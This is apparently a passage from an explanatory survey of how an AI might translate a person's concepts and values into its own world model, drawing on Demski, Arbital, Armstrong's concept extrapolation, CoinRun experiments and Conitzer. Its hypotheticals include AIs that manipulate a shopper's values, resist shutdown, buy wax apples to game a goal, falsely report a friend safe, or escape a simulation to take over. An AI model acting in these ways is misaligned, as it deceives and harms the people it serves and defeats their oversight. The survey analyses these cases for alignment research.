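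The AI can have all the relevant information even when no linear translation exists. Suppose it represents a pair of socks by two numbers, each 1 for a black sock and 0 for a white one, and the person cares whether they match. The descriptions of the two matching pairs, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, add up to $(1,1)$, as do those of the two mismatched pairs, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Any weighted sum of the two numbers therefore has the same total over the matching pairs as over the mismatched ones. But her feature is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, so its totals are 2 and 0. In general, a linear translation exists exactly when every such equation between the AI's descriptions also holds between hers. It would exist if the AI had a separate feature for "matching".

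The translation also has to be consistent with her beliefs. If $\hat\epsilon(o)$ describes, in the AI's features, what she believes when she observes $o$, then $\Psi(\hat\epsilon(o))$ must equal $\epsilon(o)$. When both conditions hold, the AI's model can represent any values and ratings that the person's own model can. If the AI's model is also complete, the AI can recover $G$ exactly from her ratings. Nobody has to know $\Psi$ for this to work, as long as it exists.

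Lang and Forré suggest a way to do this in practice, though they haven't tried it. They would use a large neural network's internal activity as $\hat\lambda$, adapt the network to represent events as the rater does, and use the adapted version as $\hat\epsilon$. Training would fit a weighted sum of the adapted network's features to her ratings. The same weights, applied to the original network's features, would then score what really happened. The adapted network has much the same role as the human simulator in the SmartVault, but it is useful here because the system uses it only to interpret the ratings, not to answer questions about the diamond.

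As evidence that linear translations exist, they cite research that finds human-interpretable features as weighted sums of a language model's internal activity. They also think the network would have to be very capable, since a person may care whether a proof is correct when she can't check it herself. They consider the adapted network the weakest part of the proposal. If the only difficulty is that the rater can't see everything, showing the network only what she saw may be enough. Otherwise they suggest prompting it to think like a typical evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. But a prompt may change a network's answers without changing its internal activity, and a half-trained network may not have the same blind spots as a person.

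States that look alike to the rater also cause trouble. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and can press a button, and the rater sees the grid only from below. She can't tell a scene from its upside-down mirror image, so her ratings don't rule out a reward for pressing in one and a penalty for pressing in the other. Lang and Forré remove the ambiguity by assuming that she doesn't care which way up the scene is, which is surely right for the button. For the two diamonds, they would have to assume that the owner doesn't care which one she has, and if that were wrong, her ratings couldn't be used to correct it.

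The function $\lambda$ involves a similar assumption. It gives the true strength of each of the person's features in every possible course of events, including ones she could never evaluate. It must therefore specify whether a printed apple has the feature "apple". If printed apples are a separate feature in the AI's model, and she sometimes knows she is rating one, her ratings will show how much she likes them. That may be all a helpful AI needs, provided she has a settled view. If she has never thought about printed apples, the theory treats whatever rating she happens to give as a fact about her values.

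## Letting the person's own standards decide

When the shopper first rates a printed apple, she may not want her initial reaction to settle whether it counts as an apple. She might want to taste it, find out how the printer works, or think about it overnight. She may also have views about how people ought to change their minds, for example that they should listen to botanists and ignore advertisements. Some researchers think standards like these should determine the translation, rather than a concept-matching rule imposed from outside.

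Abram Demski developed this view in a 2021 follow-up to Wentworth's post that shares its main title, *The Pointers Problem*. His main examples are concepts that have no clean counterpart in a better model of the world.

### Ancestral ghosts

One simple answer to Wentworth's question about the person who wants ghosts to be happy is that there are no ghosts to be unhappy, so the AI can turn to the person's other wishes. Demski therefore makes the example harder. He imagines a community where nearly everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors and cites them to explain why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives, and where one woman then learns that there are no ghosts.

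Even this needn't be a problem for a good enough AI. If it can predict how the news would change her values, it can serve the values she would end up with. But suppose she doesn't trust her own reaction. She knows she would eventually find something to believe and something to do, but she sees no reason now to think that it would be good. Demski gives three possible reactions:

- She drops the ghosts from her explanations and otherwise keeps her values. She still thinks lying is wrong.
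- She drops every value that she used to explain by ghosts. She still enjoys pleasure, beauty and dancing, but no longer cares much about truth, family or hard work.
- She keeps some of these values and drops others, perhaps by working out which ones she would have come to hold anyway and which ones the belief in ghosts distorted.

A map like de Blanc's compares only how states behave, so it gives no reason to prefer one reaction to another. Demski thinks the person needs philosophical help, and that their instinctive reaction shouldn't count as revealing their true values.

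One commenter on Demski's post doubts that the example is very worrying, because few of a real person's values depend on ghosts. Someone who wants to protect her family would still want to. Another thinks a much smaller example is enough to raise the problem, such as a man who lights incense for ghosts. It seems obvious that an AI shouldn't light incense for ghosts that don't exist, but something other than ghosts must explain why he does it. He may like the smell, or want to do what his neighbours do, and some of these reasons may reflect things he values. So even here, someone has to decide which part of the habit matters to him.

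### Depression as a network

Some concepts, unlike that of a ghost, correspond to something real but get its structure wrong. Demski's example is depression. Suppose five symptoms, such as low mood and poor sleep, tend to occur together. A model could link every pair of symptoms directly, which takes ten links, or link each symptom to one hidden variable, "depression", which takes five. The model with the hidden variable is shorter and may be quicker to use, so it suits a brain with limited capacity whether or not any single condition exists. According to Demski, many psychologists think depression is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another.

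However, anyone who believes in the hidden variable believes in an extra fact, which could in principle vary independently of the symptoms, and people can come to care about that fact. Demski imagines people who want to get rid of depression but can't hold the detailed network in their minds. They ask for help from an AI that models all the links but has no variable for depression. The AI could make them believe that depression is gone, which would satisfy the literal translation. Or it could use their cruder model, but then it would help them less than it might.

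Wentworth's alternative is to look for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski thinks this is close but not quite right, partly because there may be no good translation. A method that always returns the best one available will then return a bad one, and the AI will pursue it. Demski wants the system to fail gracefully in that case, and he would prefer this to follow from how people define its goal, without a separate safeguard.

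Demski also doubts that translation is what the person should want. She can't follow the AI's model, so a translation into it isn't much use to her as a test. But she can have reasons to believe the AI judges depression better than she does. He compares this to meeting a psychiatrist who also has a philosophy degree, a doctorate in research psychology and a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. Most people would trust this psychiatrist over themselves about how depressed a friend is, even if they couldn't follow the theory.

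In simplified form, let $D$ be whether a friend is depressed, $a$ the AI's verdict and $h$ the person's own. She has reason to rely on the AI if, by her own probabilities,

$$P(a = D) > P(h = D)$$

Suppose she thinks the AI is right 90% of the time and she is right 70% of the time. She also thinks that their mistakes are independent and that the friend is as likely to be depressed as not. If they disagree, the odds that the AI is right are $0.9 \times 0.3$ to $0.1 \times 0.7$, so she should be about 79% confident in its verdict. The AI's target can't be agreement with her, $P(a = h)$, because the AI could achieve agreement by fooling her.

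Demski proposes that an AI should pursue a person's values using models that, according to that person's own beliefs, track what they care about well. This works for wax apples, since the shopper already believes that someone who cuts an apple open can judge it better than someone who only looks. Printed apples are harder, because the inequality requires a truth $D$ to track. Demski accepts that hidden variables may not objectively exist, and concludes that people have to say what would count as a more accurate model of them. People might even decide to abandon "depression" and restate their wishes in terms of the linked conditions.

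### Reporting an error

In a comment on Wentworth's original post, Demski argued that if an AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese and a person doesn't, she won't trust its plans, even if it has her values exactly right. Like Kosoy, he therefore wants the AI to start from the person's beliefs as well as her values, though he means the beliefs she would endorse on reflection. She loses nothing by this, because an AI that starts from her beliefs will also trust any of its discoveries that she has good reason to trust. He didn't think anyone could find, or needed, a general method for matching concepts between models.

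Wentworth disagreed about the general method. He accepted that correspondence fails outright for ghosts, but thought a method could report an error in such cases, as a calculator does when someone divides by zero, and still give correct answers elsewhere. He expected few errors if natural abstraction holds. He agreed that there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors and that people would still need philosophical tools for them.

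It seems sensible for the method to translate "tree" and let the person decide what to do about "ghost". But someone has to choose how bad a match must be before the method reports an error. A strict method would reject "depression" because no single condition matches it, while a lenient one would accept the network of symptoms as close enough. "Apple" needs a different kind of report because, once there are printed apples, it has two good counterparts. A method that looked only for bad matches would pick one without telling the shopper that there was a choice.

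### Rescuing the utility function

People have often learned that something they cared about was not what they thought. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an entry on a website that explains alignment ideas, proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, people should by default feel about Y as they felt about X.

Its main example is a species that values warmth for its own sake and wants the world to be warm, whether or not anyone feels it. Scientists then show that heat is the disordered motion of particles. One reaction is to conclude that there was never any real heat, only particles without a temperature, and to despair. The other is to conclude that valuable things can have parts and that heat is still there in the warm water, just as nobody stops believing in socks on learning that they consist of threads. Arbital argues that "there is really no such thing as heat" is a proposal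 to value only the kind of heat that doesn't consist of anything else, though it sounds like a discovery.

The rule handles depression fairly well, since the network of linked conditions takes over the role of the single one. It works less well if the old concept covered two different things. If the species had also valued the "heat" of chilli peppers, it would have to decide whether peppers and fireplaces were both still valuable. The shopper faces a similar decision about apples from trees and apples from printers.

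Nothing plays the role of Y for ghosts. Arbital considers a similar case in which people had come to believe that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid made warmth good. When they learn there is no caloric, it seems more sensible to go back to the feelings about warmth they had before the false theory than to value whatever is nearest to caloric, perhaps electricity. They can then attach those earlier feelings to the motion of particles. Arbital suggests the same for someone who thought that goodness was whatever God wants and then stopped believing in God. This approach favours asking what the woman cared about before anyone told her about ghosts, though she may have grown up believing in them and have no earlier feelings to return to.

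A related Arbital entry discusses whether someone who asks for orange juice should get lemonade if there is no orange juice in the fridge. The rule doesn't settle this, because orange juice doesn't consist of lemonade. An error report would prevent substitutions like bringing lemonade without asking.

Arbital acknowledges that consistency can't justify the rule. Someone who stops caring about warmth altogether is consistent, as is someone who values moving particles, and neither wants to become the other. The argument is for people who are still confused, and it appeals to their sense that ending up valuing nothing would be strange. Arbital concedes that one could call this circular, since it uses an unrevised idea of what people should do to recommend a way of revising that idea. A person who doesn't share the intuition has no reason to accept the rule, which is the right result if her own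 standards should decide.

### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the paper on Occam's razor, has worked on a more general version of the problem. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *model splintering* for cases where features that used to occur together stop doing so, and a concept built on them no longer applies well. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

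Their example is the definition of death. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always came together. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI that used the old definition would arrest heart surgeons for killing their patients. Most people now define death as brain death, and if doctors could rebuild brains, the definition would have to change again.

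In an interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes a simple formalism for this. A model has a set of features and a probability distribution over their values. To compare a simple model with a detailed one, translate the detailed features into the simple ones and check whether the probabilities agree. If $Q$ and $Q'$ are the simple and detailed distributions and $r$ is the translation, the test for a pure refinement is

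$$r(Q') = Q$$

For example, suppose the shopper's model assigns a 10% probability to an object having grown on an apple tree and having apple flesh, and 90% to it having neither feature. A more detailed model assigns 6% to Galas and 4% to Braeburns. Grouping the varieties gives 10% again, so the detailed model only refines hers. But if it assigns 8% to objects with both features and 2% to objects with apple flesh that came from a printer, the probabilities no longer match, because her model assigned zero probability to apple flesh that didn't grow on a tree. "Apple" could then mean either something that grew on an apple tree or something with apple flesh.

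The formalism detects the split but doesn't choose between the features. Armstrong isn't sure it is useful, except as a tool for thinking. It is so general that one can easily make up examples where extrapolation works and others where it fails.

Armstrong thinks that some concepts have only one reasonable extrapolation and others have several. A car in a new colour is still a car, but "temperature" has at least two reasonable extrapolations, the quantity that physicists measure and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. He says that "air" and "fire", as ancient Greek physics used them, have no real extrapolation, although his interviewer, Daniel Filan, points out that he still talks about air and fire and that people mostly agree about what they are. Moral concepts can also change a great deal. Armstrong sees votes for women as a fairly direct extension of the American declaration that all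 men are created equal, though the people who wrote it didn't intend that.

Armstrong hopes for an extrapolation that is good enough from a human point of view. He doesn't believe there is a true human value function to find. He thinks it is harder to get a good extrapolation onto the list of candidates than to choose one from that list. If an AI learns from videos of happy people, the hypothesis that people want such videos fits the data perfectly. Armstrong expects "people want real people to be happy" to rank not far behind, since it explains the videos much better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter would. He says he believes this strongly but has no proof.

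New data can help produce the list. In one of Armstrong's image tests, each training picture shows either two zeros or two ones, with one digit above the other. A person sees two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but every curve of every digit would also predict the label. If the AI then sees many unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, the upper and lower digits become the features worth distinguishing. Similarly, the arrival of printers makes it worth asking the shopper about an apple's origin. This partly answers the worry that no one can list all the doubtful cases in advance, because the AI can generate the question when the case turns up. But if the AI created the case itself, it may be late to ask by then.

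### The coin at the end of the level

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on a simple video game. A character starts at the left of a level and gets a reward for reaching a coin, while avoiding lava and monsters. In training, the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" fitted the rewards equally well. The researchers trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

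Their own method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), compared the first 50 steps in each of 50 new levels, without rewards, with the training data. It produced two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two. Another agent showed a person one picture typical of each candidate, and the person chose the coin. That agent then practised for 100,000 steps with the coin as its reward.

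| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over moving right at random |
|---|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% | – |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| With one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The agents' behaviour supports the numbers. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the problem of extending goals correctly is solvable, which is a lot to infer from one game in which the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. ACE is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it finds its candidates. Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agents also had some experience of the new levels, though very little compared with the original training.

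*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that in this game, varying the coin's position even slightly during training is enough for an agent to learn the intended goal. Concept extrapolation therefore matters most when the training data contain no such variation. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on this case, in which a misleading feature matches the intended one in every labelled example. Because the data then don't determine the correct generalisation, the paper proposes learning a set of concepts instead of one.

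A rival method, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), assumes that the AI can train in situations where the goals call for different actions, and that the reward for the true goal is reliable in those situations. The paper acknowledges that this reward may be wrong and suggests that future work treat the true goal as uncertain. For printed apples, someone would have to decide whether they count as apples before the reward could be reliable.

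In the coin game, one choice by a person was enough because the person knew what the designers wanted. If an AI shows the shopper a printed apple and she has no view, her choice shows only what she picked that day. Armstrong calls asking a human a stopgap. He would eventually like to idealise human feedback, which is itself a form of extrapolation.

### Extrapolated volition

The broadest idealisation is Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), which defines people's values as what they would think if they were somewhat smarter, knew somewhat more and had grown up longer together. An AI that followed CEV would try to work out what an imaginary society would decide under ideal conditions, and do it. The version for one person, extrapolated volition, is what she would want if she knew all the facts and had reasoned well about them.

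The AI would reason about what the woman who has lost her belief in ghosts would conclude after a great deal of careful thought. She would work out her own rule about ghosts, so the AI wouldn't need one. She could also revise her standards for revising concepts. If she wanted to go back to her feelings before the ghosts, the AI would take that into account. Arbital suggests that the best justification for extrapolated volition would be that we know of no better candidate for the theory we would reach if we thought for longer.

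This makes extrapolated volition very flexible, but the description leaves most of the procedure unspecified. "Somewhat smarter" could mean many things, and choosing one requires a standard, which leads to the same regress as any choice of idealisation. Accepting the person's present standards could stop the regress, but those standards may be inadequate for making the choice.

### When standards conflict

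Arbital gives the example of Alice, who believes that ownership can pass between people only by consent. She then learns that property consists of atoms and that her body constantly exchanges gases with the public atmosphere. She could give up the idea of ownership, say that she owns a changing collection of atoms, or start again from her feelings about ownership and just rewards. Her theory didn't come from a factual mistake, so she may well prefer to keep it.

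It is hard to turn this into a general policy about which moral theories an AI should preserve. Alice wouldn't feel helped if an AI discarded a theory she cherished. Much of what people value most, such as the belief that all sapient beings have rights, is also an explicit theory that no baby is born with. Some of these theories owe a lot to beliefs that Arbital regards as mistaken. For example, it says Christian theology seems to have helped bring about opposition to slavery. But Arbital also argues that people are very bad at constructing moral theories and that most current ones are incoherent, evil or both.

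One suggestion is to work out the results of both policies and let one person look at them, on the assumption that one result will be horrifying. An objection on Arbital is that an ancient Greek might have recoiled from a future where people cared little for glorious death in battle, and so chosen the policy we think is wrong.

Armstrong's reply to conflicts like these is to be conservative and take a mix of the candidates. He suggests adding their logarithms, so that each one matters most when it is doing badly. Suppose the shopper gives an AI £16. Apples from a tree cost £1 and printed ones cost 20p, and it is unclear whether she would count the printed ones. If $g$ is the number from a tree and $p$ the number from a printer, one candidate counts $g$ apples and the other counts $g + p$. An AI that maximises the plain sum of the two counts buys 80 printed apples. If it maximises

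$$\log g + \log(g + p)$$

it buys 10 from a tree and 30 from a printer. If only tree-grown apples count, she would rather have had 16 of those, but 10 is much better than none.

Mixing fails when candidates are exact opposites. In the AXRP interview, Filan imagines wanting a high bank balance. One extrapolation is that he will always want it high, and another is that he will want it low once the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, passes a certain length. After that point, the two are opposites and average to zero. Because the blockchain keeps growing, he could raise this problem about any value on any day.

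Armstrong replies that a person who was going to change in this way would normally show some sign of it. He also expects strange candidates to cancel out. If someone now values human life at 1, a candidate that drops this value to 0 tomorrow and another that raises it to 2 average to 1. Filan asks why these two would be equally likely, and Armstrong compares the question to the problem of induction, or why anyone should expect the future to resemble the past. He would appeal to simplicity and to what people say about their own preferences, since hardly anyone would agree to have their values reversed because a blockchain got longer.

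That is a good reason to ignore the blockchain, but it relies on the normative assumption that what people say about their preferences is evidence of what they value. It also doesn't help with printed apples if the shopper's standards don't favour either candidate. A mix may then be the best an AI can do, and she may find it acceptable.

### When an AI can change the standards

Demski's test for trusting an AI depends on what the person believes, so an AI that only seemed to be a brilliant psychiatrist would pass it. An AI that is trying to satisfy a person's values while still uncertain what they are also has an incentive to change them into values that are easier to satisfy. For example, it could save money by persuading the shopper to prefer wax apples to real ones.

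One reply is that the AI should always serve the person as she is now, or was a moment ago. It then gains nothing by making her prefer wax tomorrow, because it serves the values she has today. Good revisions are still possible, since her present standards can include a wish to learn more and change her mind. But the AI's goal shifts whenever she changes, so it will be as inconsistent over time as she is. A more stable goal would be to serve the values she had when the AI was switched on. However, the AI might then manipulate her later self, or stop her from shutting it down, if her earlier values supported that.

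Extrapolated volition has a stranger version of the problem. Demski imagines that the ideal society inside the thought experiment realises its purpose and simulates the real world to make better decisions. The simulation would include a copy of the AI, and if that copy could escape, it might take over the society's deliberations and make their conclusions easy to satisfy. Demski doesn't claim this is a practical worry, since people might reasonably assume it away or add safeguards.

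He considers a proposal, which he tentatively attributes to Armstrong, to delete the routes by which the AI could manipulate people from its model before it chooses what to do. Someone first has to say which routes are manipulative, but a good argument and a slick sales pitch may use the same route. Deleting routes can also make the model unrealistic. Suppose Sally and Ben are in the same room and equally suggestible, but the AI has to treat Sally as immune to manipulation. It may then make plans that wrongly rely on them reacting differently to the same words.

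Demski's more hopeful suggestion is to give the AI feedback about how to interpret its goal, including feedback that manipulating people is a misreading of it. The AI would then have to treat every piece of feedback as fallible evidence. He doesn't have a finished method, but the idea fits how people treat their own standards. Someone who discovers that a salesman manipulated her usually gives less weight to what she decided in the shop.

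### Ants and their helpers

All these proposals assume that a person's standards give some guidance about new possibilities. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 book on the ethics of AI, Conitzer questions whether this holds for an AI as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. He can't give examples of options that no human could imagine, so he writes seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants according to the ants' own concepts.

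In one scenario, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so they don't know what to do when a disease kills the colonies. In another, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on enormous farms and release them next to the ants. The ants would object if they could understand what an anteater farm is, but they can't.

Restricting the humans makes them safer but less useful. If the humans may only give the ants information, they can tell them where food is but can't explain a fungus. If the humans may act only in ways that ants would recognise, they can steer an infected ant away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal. In another memoir, the humans may do anything that leaves the ants' way of life untouched. They fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect the ants, but the ants stay on Earth in unmodified anthills,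 though they might have liked to see other planets.

The last memoir is the closest to extrapolated volition. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that they would probably like to travel near the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand relativity would no longer be much like an ant. The Council could decide to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would mostly reflect its own view of what is good for ants.

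The analogy leaves out that people have standards about revising their concepts, which ants presumably don't. A person can't imagine every option an AI might discover, but she can ask it to explain what it finds, or forbid it to do anything to her that she couldn't understand in principle. Conitzer's memoirs offer a partial answer, because in them a rule against actions that the ants can't understand leaves them to die of the fungus. A person who adopted a similar rule might be giving up something just as valuable without knowing it.

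Conitzer considers several other replies. One is that AI might surpass people in every field and still discover little that people couldn't grasp with effort and help. He doubts this, partly because physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum mechanics after a century. Another is that the dangerous systems might be superhuman only in some respects, such as speed or engineering. He finds this more realistic and thinks ordinary alignment methods make sense for such systems. A third is that if there are objective facts about right and wrong, a superintelligent AI might discover them without guidance from people, though these facts might not favour what people want.

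He also calls the alignment of superintelligent AI "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well might require solving every problem in philosophy. He doesn't conclude that it is hopeless, because computer scientists often find good approximate solutions to problems they can't solve efficiently in full. People who know what they are giving up may also accept some of the restricted forms of help. An AI limited to actions the shopper could recognise would still bring her an apple, but it couldn't save the orchard from a blight by a method she couldn't follow.

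## Where the choice sits in value specification

Under Christiano's definition, called *intent alignment*, an AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what the person wants it to do. The definition doesn't require success, so an assistant that tries to bring apples and drops them on the way home is still aligned. The 2024 post on personal and universal concepts supports this separation of trying from succeeding, but points out that "what the person wants" and "what the AI is trying to do" are personal concepts with different inputs. They can't match exactly, so a definition has to say how they should be related.

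The post relates them through the world. Let $P_H$ be a concept that the person values, $P_A$ a concept that the AI optimises for, and $U$ a universal concept. The AI is *partially aligned* with the person if some $U$ meets two conditions:

- $U$ is a reasonable translation of $P_H$. (The post says "faithful".)
- $U$ and $P_A$ are in robust correspondence, so the AI brings about $U$ when it optimises for $P_A$.

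The AI is *fully aligned* if this holds for every concept the person values and the AI gives those concepts the same priorities as the person does. If both could observe everything, $P_H$, $P_A$ and $U$ could be the same concept. The definition would then reduce to the older idea that an aligned AI has the same utility function as the person.

The definition requires only that some suitable $U$ exists. If "apple" has two reasonable translations, one that includes printed apples and one that excludes them, an AI that reliably pursues either is partially aligned. That seems right for a single errand. Over many errands, though, an AI could accept printed apples when it shops and reject them when it checks a delivery. It would satisfy the definition each time, but the person it shops for would have good reason to complain about the inconsistency.

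Robustness is always relative to an environment and a way of optimising, so an AI may be aligned at a village market and stop being aligned when it starts buying from suppliers who fake their fruit. The post acknowledges this and concludes that people would have to keep refining an AI's concepts as it moves into new domains.

### Two bowls of wax

The two conditions can fail separately. Suppose an AI cuts a sample from everything it buys and never mistakes wax for fruit. Its goal, however, is for the shopper to judge that there is an apple in the bowl, so it buys a wax apple because wax is cheaper. Its goal is in robust correspondence with a universal concept, the literal translation, but that concept isn't a reasonable translation of what she wants.

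In a second AI, the translation is fine but the correspondence fails. Its target is "real apple", and it recognises apples with a scanner that measures colour, shape and weight. The scanner accepts 500 of the objects on sale, of which 495 are real apples and five are wax. If the AI picked one of these at random, it would get a real apple 99% of the time. But it looks for the cheapest objects that pass, which are the five wax apples, so it fills the bowl with wax too.

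A better scanner would fix the second AI but not the first. By Christiano's definition, the second AI is aligned, because it is trying to bring real apples and just isn't very good at it. By the 2024 post's definition, it isn't even partially aligned. The post's definition makes "misaligned" cover honest mistakes as well as bad goals, which loses some of the clarity of Christiano's. The difference shrinks if the AI knows that its scanner can be fooled. It could then treat a suspiciously cheap apple as a reason to check further, which would make its concept more robust.

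### Neighbouring problems

Choosing a translation is easy to confuse with several other tasks:

| Task | Question | In the shopper's case |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a translation | Which universal concept is what she meant? | Does a printed apple count? |
| Outer alignment | What training signal would give good results if an AI optimised for it? | Should the AI score points for her smile or for a DNA test? |
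| Value learning | What do her words, choices and ratings show about what she wants? | Why did she pay more for the Gala? |
| Finding internal concepts | What does the AI's network represent, and where? | Which activity in the network tracks real apples? |
| Motivation | What would make the AI pursue the right concept? | Will it buy real apples when she can't check? |

Researchers disagree about the border between the first two. The 2024 post argues that a reward function is a personal concept, because it works only with what a training process can observe, and that a translation is the standard for judging it. For example, a DNA test would pass a printed apple that copies a real one cell by cell, and whether that is a flaw in the test depends on the translation. Wentworth regards outer alignment as mostly the pointers problem, and the problem of pointing to a person's values as part of it.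 The disagreement is largely about terms, but it explains why some discussions of outer alignment seem to include the choice of a translation and others seem to take that choice as given.

Soares (2015) addresses most of these tasks together in *The Value Learning Problem*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research organisation that studies the dangers of superhuman AI. On motivation, he observes that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't conclude that contraception is wrong. An AI could likewise work out exactly what its programmers intended and have no inclination to do it. The programmers therefore have to build it to pursue their intentions as well as understand them.

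Soares doubts that anyone could write down the right goal by hand. He discusses an early proposal to train a simple system to recognise happy faces and voices, then have a more intelligent system bring about as much recognised happiness as possible. The easiest way to do that would be to make enormous numbers of cheap machines that imitate happy people. The goal doesn't specify the size or moral worth of whatever looks happy, so an optimiser will push both to any extreme that raises the count. If people forbid one loophole, the system will use the next, and people can't list them all. For example, in a 2002 experiment, an algorithm that was supposed to design an oscillating circuit turned the tracks on its circuit board into a radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

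The alternative is to train a system on labelled outcomes, much as programmers train one to recognise cats in videos. But the labels have to refer to something in the system's model of the world, so the system can face what de Blanc calls an ontological crisis when that model changes. In Soares's example, a system has learned to make diamond by counting suitably bonded carbon atoms. When it adopts nuclear physics, it finds protons, neutrons and electrons but no carbon atoms, and becomes indifferent between almost all outcomes.

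He comes closer to the problem of printed apples when he discusses what the labels leave out. A good system would notice features that its training data barely cover, and ask about them. But it might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about altitude, and not ask whether happy-looking people need brains until long after the programmers have lost interest. Requiring the system to ask the important questions early enough is demanding, and it still assumes that the programmers know the answers.

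Soares also gives an example where value learning leads to the literal translation. An operator has a friend who has to go into hiding. The AI can take the friend to safety, or abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the savings on improving the operator's life. In either case, it reports that the friend is safe. If the operator trusts the report, she may prefer what she observes in the second case, though hardly anyone would choose it knowing what had happened. A method that expresses her preferences only in terms of observations will get them wrong here.

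Arbital's *Value identification problem* groups such difficulties under one name, the problem of pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced AI and distinguishing them from the rest. Its list includes:

- how to say "strawberry" to an AI so that it brings strawberries and not plastic ones
- how to get from the pixels of healthy patients on a webcam to a goal about the real patients
- how to link a utility function to a model of the world that nobody has seen yet
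- how to make an AI want outcomes in the world and not just certain sensory events
- how to stop an AI that is supposed to make people happy from filling the universe with the smallest objects that can be happy

In most of these items, the choice of a translation is taken for granted. Everyone agrees that a plastic strawberry is wrong, so the only task is to convey this to the AI. The list doesn't include a printed strawberry. The last item comes closest to raising the choice, because whether the smallest happy objects are "people" depends on how someone translates that word.

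### Inferring concepts along with values

By 2023, some researchers were trying to infer a person's concepts and values at the same time. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of Alice, who is looking for coffee. She much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. But the bakery is in a courtyard she can reach only through a building, and she doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, the standard method for learning goals from behaviour, assumes she knows she can walk through the building, and so infers that she prefers the restaurant.

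Their remedy is to infer two things from her route $\zeta$. One is her reward function $R$, and the other is her *construal* $\tilde{T}$, a simplified picture of which moves are possible:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\, P(R, \tilde{T})$$

Suppose Alice goes to the bakery on a day when it is easy to reach, then to the restaurant on two days when the bakery is behind the building. Assume that people go to the place they prefer 90% of the time when both seem reachable, and that both preferences are equally likely at the start. An observer who assumes that she knows about the building compares $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.009$ for preferring the bakery with $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.081$ for preferring the restaurant, which gives a 10% probability that she prefers the bakery. If the observer instead starts with even odds that she doesn't know, the calculation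 must include that case too. There, she has to go to the restaurant on the last two days whatever she prefers, which adds 0.9 to the first figure and 0.1 to the second. The probability that she prefers the bakery rises to about 83%.

Rane and colleagues also give an upper bound on how much an observer can lose by ignoring construals. The bound is proportional to the largest possible reward, to the mismatch between the real world and the person's picture of it, and to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. This last factor is 90 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 9,900 when it is 0.99, so the bound grows quickly as agents become more far-sighted. An upper bound doesn't show that the loss is usually large, so they tested whether it is with simulations in small mazes.

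In the mazes, some walkers knew they could walk through light blue squares, called notches, and others treated them as walls. In the hardest case, a walker who treated notches as walls could reach her preferred goal in only one maze out of three. The method that inferred only rewards got her preference wrong with high confidence, while the joint method got it right. When 100 people saw the same routes and were asked which goal each walker preferred, 70% answered correctly in the hardest case and 98–99% in the other three.

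People's judgements correlated at 0.970 with the joint method and at 0.757 with the other one. These correlations come from only four cases, so the hard case is better evidence. Rane and colleagues also hard-coded the one misunderstanding that the method needed to consider, and they acknowledge that real settings have countless more features.

For translation, the method helps establish what the intended concept is. If the shopper rejects a printed apple because she thinks it is plastic, joint inference could detect the mistake and avoid concluding that she dislikes printed fruit. But Alice was missing a plain fact about a door. Once the shopper knows exactly what the printer made, she is missing no such fact, and the method can't determine whether the object is an apple.

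### Saying it in English

In the comments on Wentworth's 2020 post, Richard Ngo suggested a much simpler way to find the variables in an AI's model that correspond to a person's concept. He proposed that the person describe the concept in English, since a sufficiently advanced AI would understand what she meant.

Wentworth replied that he needs the AI to *do* what he means, not just know it. Suppose someone trains an AI to maximise how often he pushes a button, then offers to push it in return for a fusion power generator design. Even if the AI knows exactly what he has in mind, it will still be willing to supply a design with side effects that he won't notice until after he has pushed the button.

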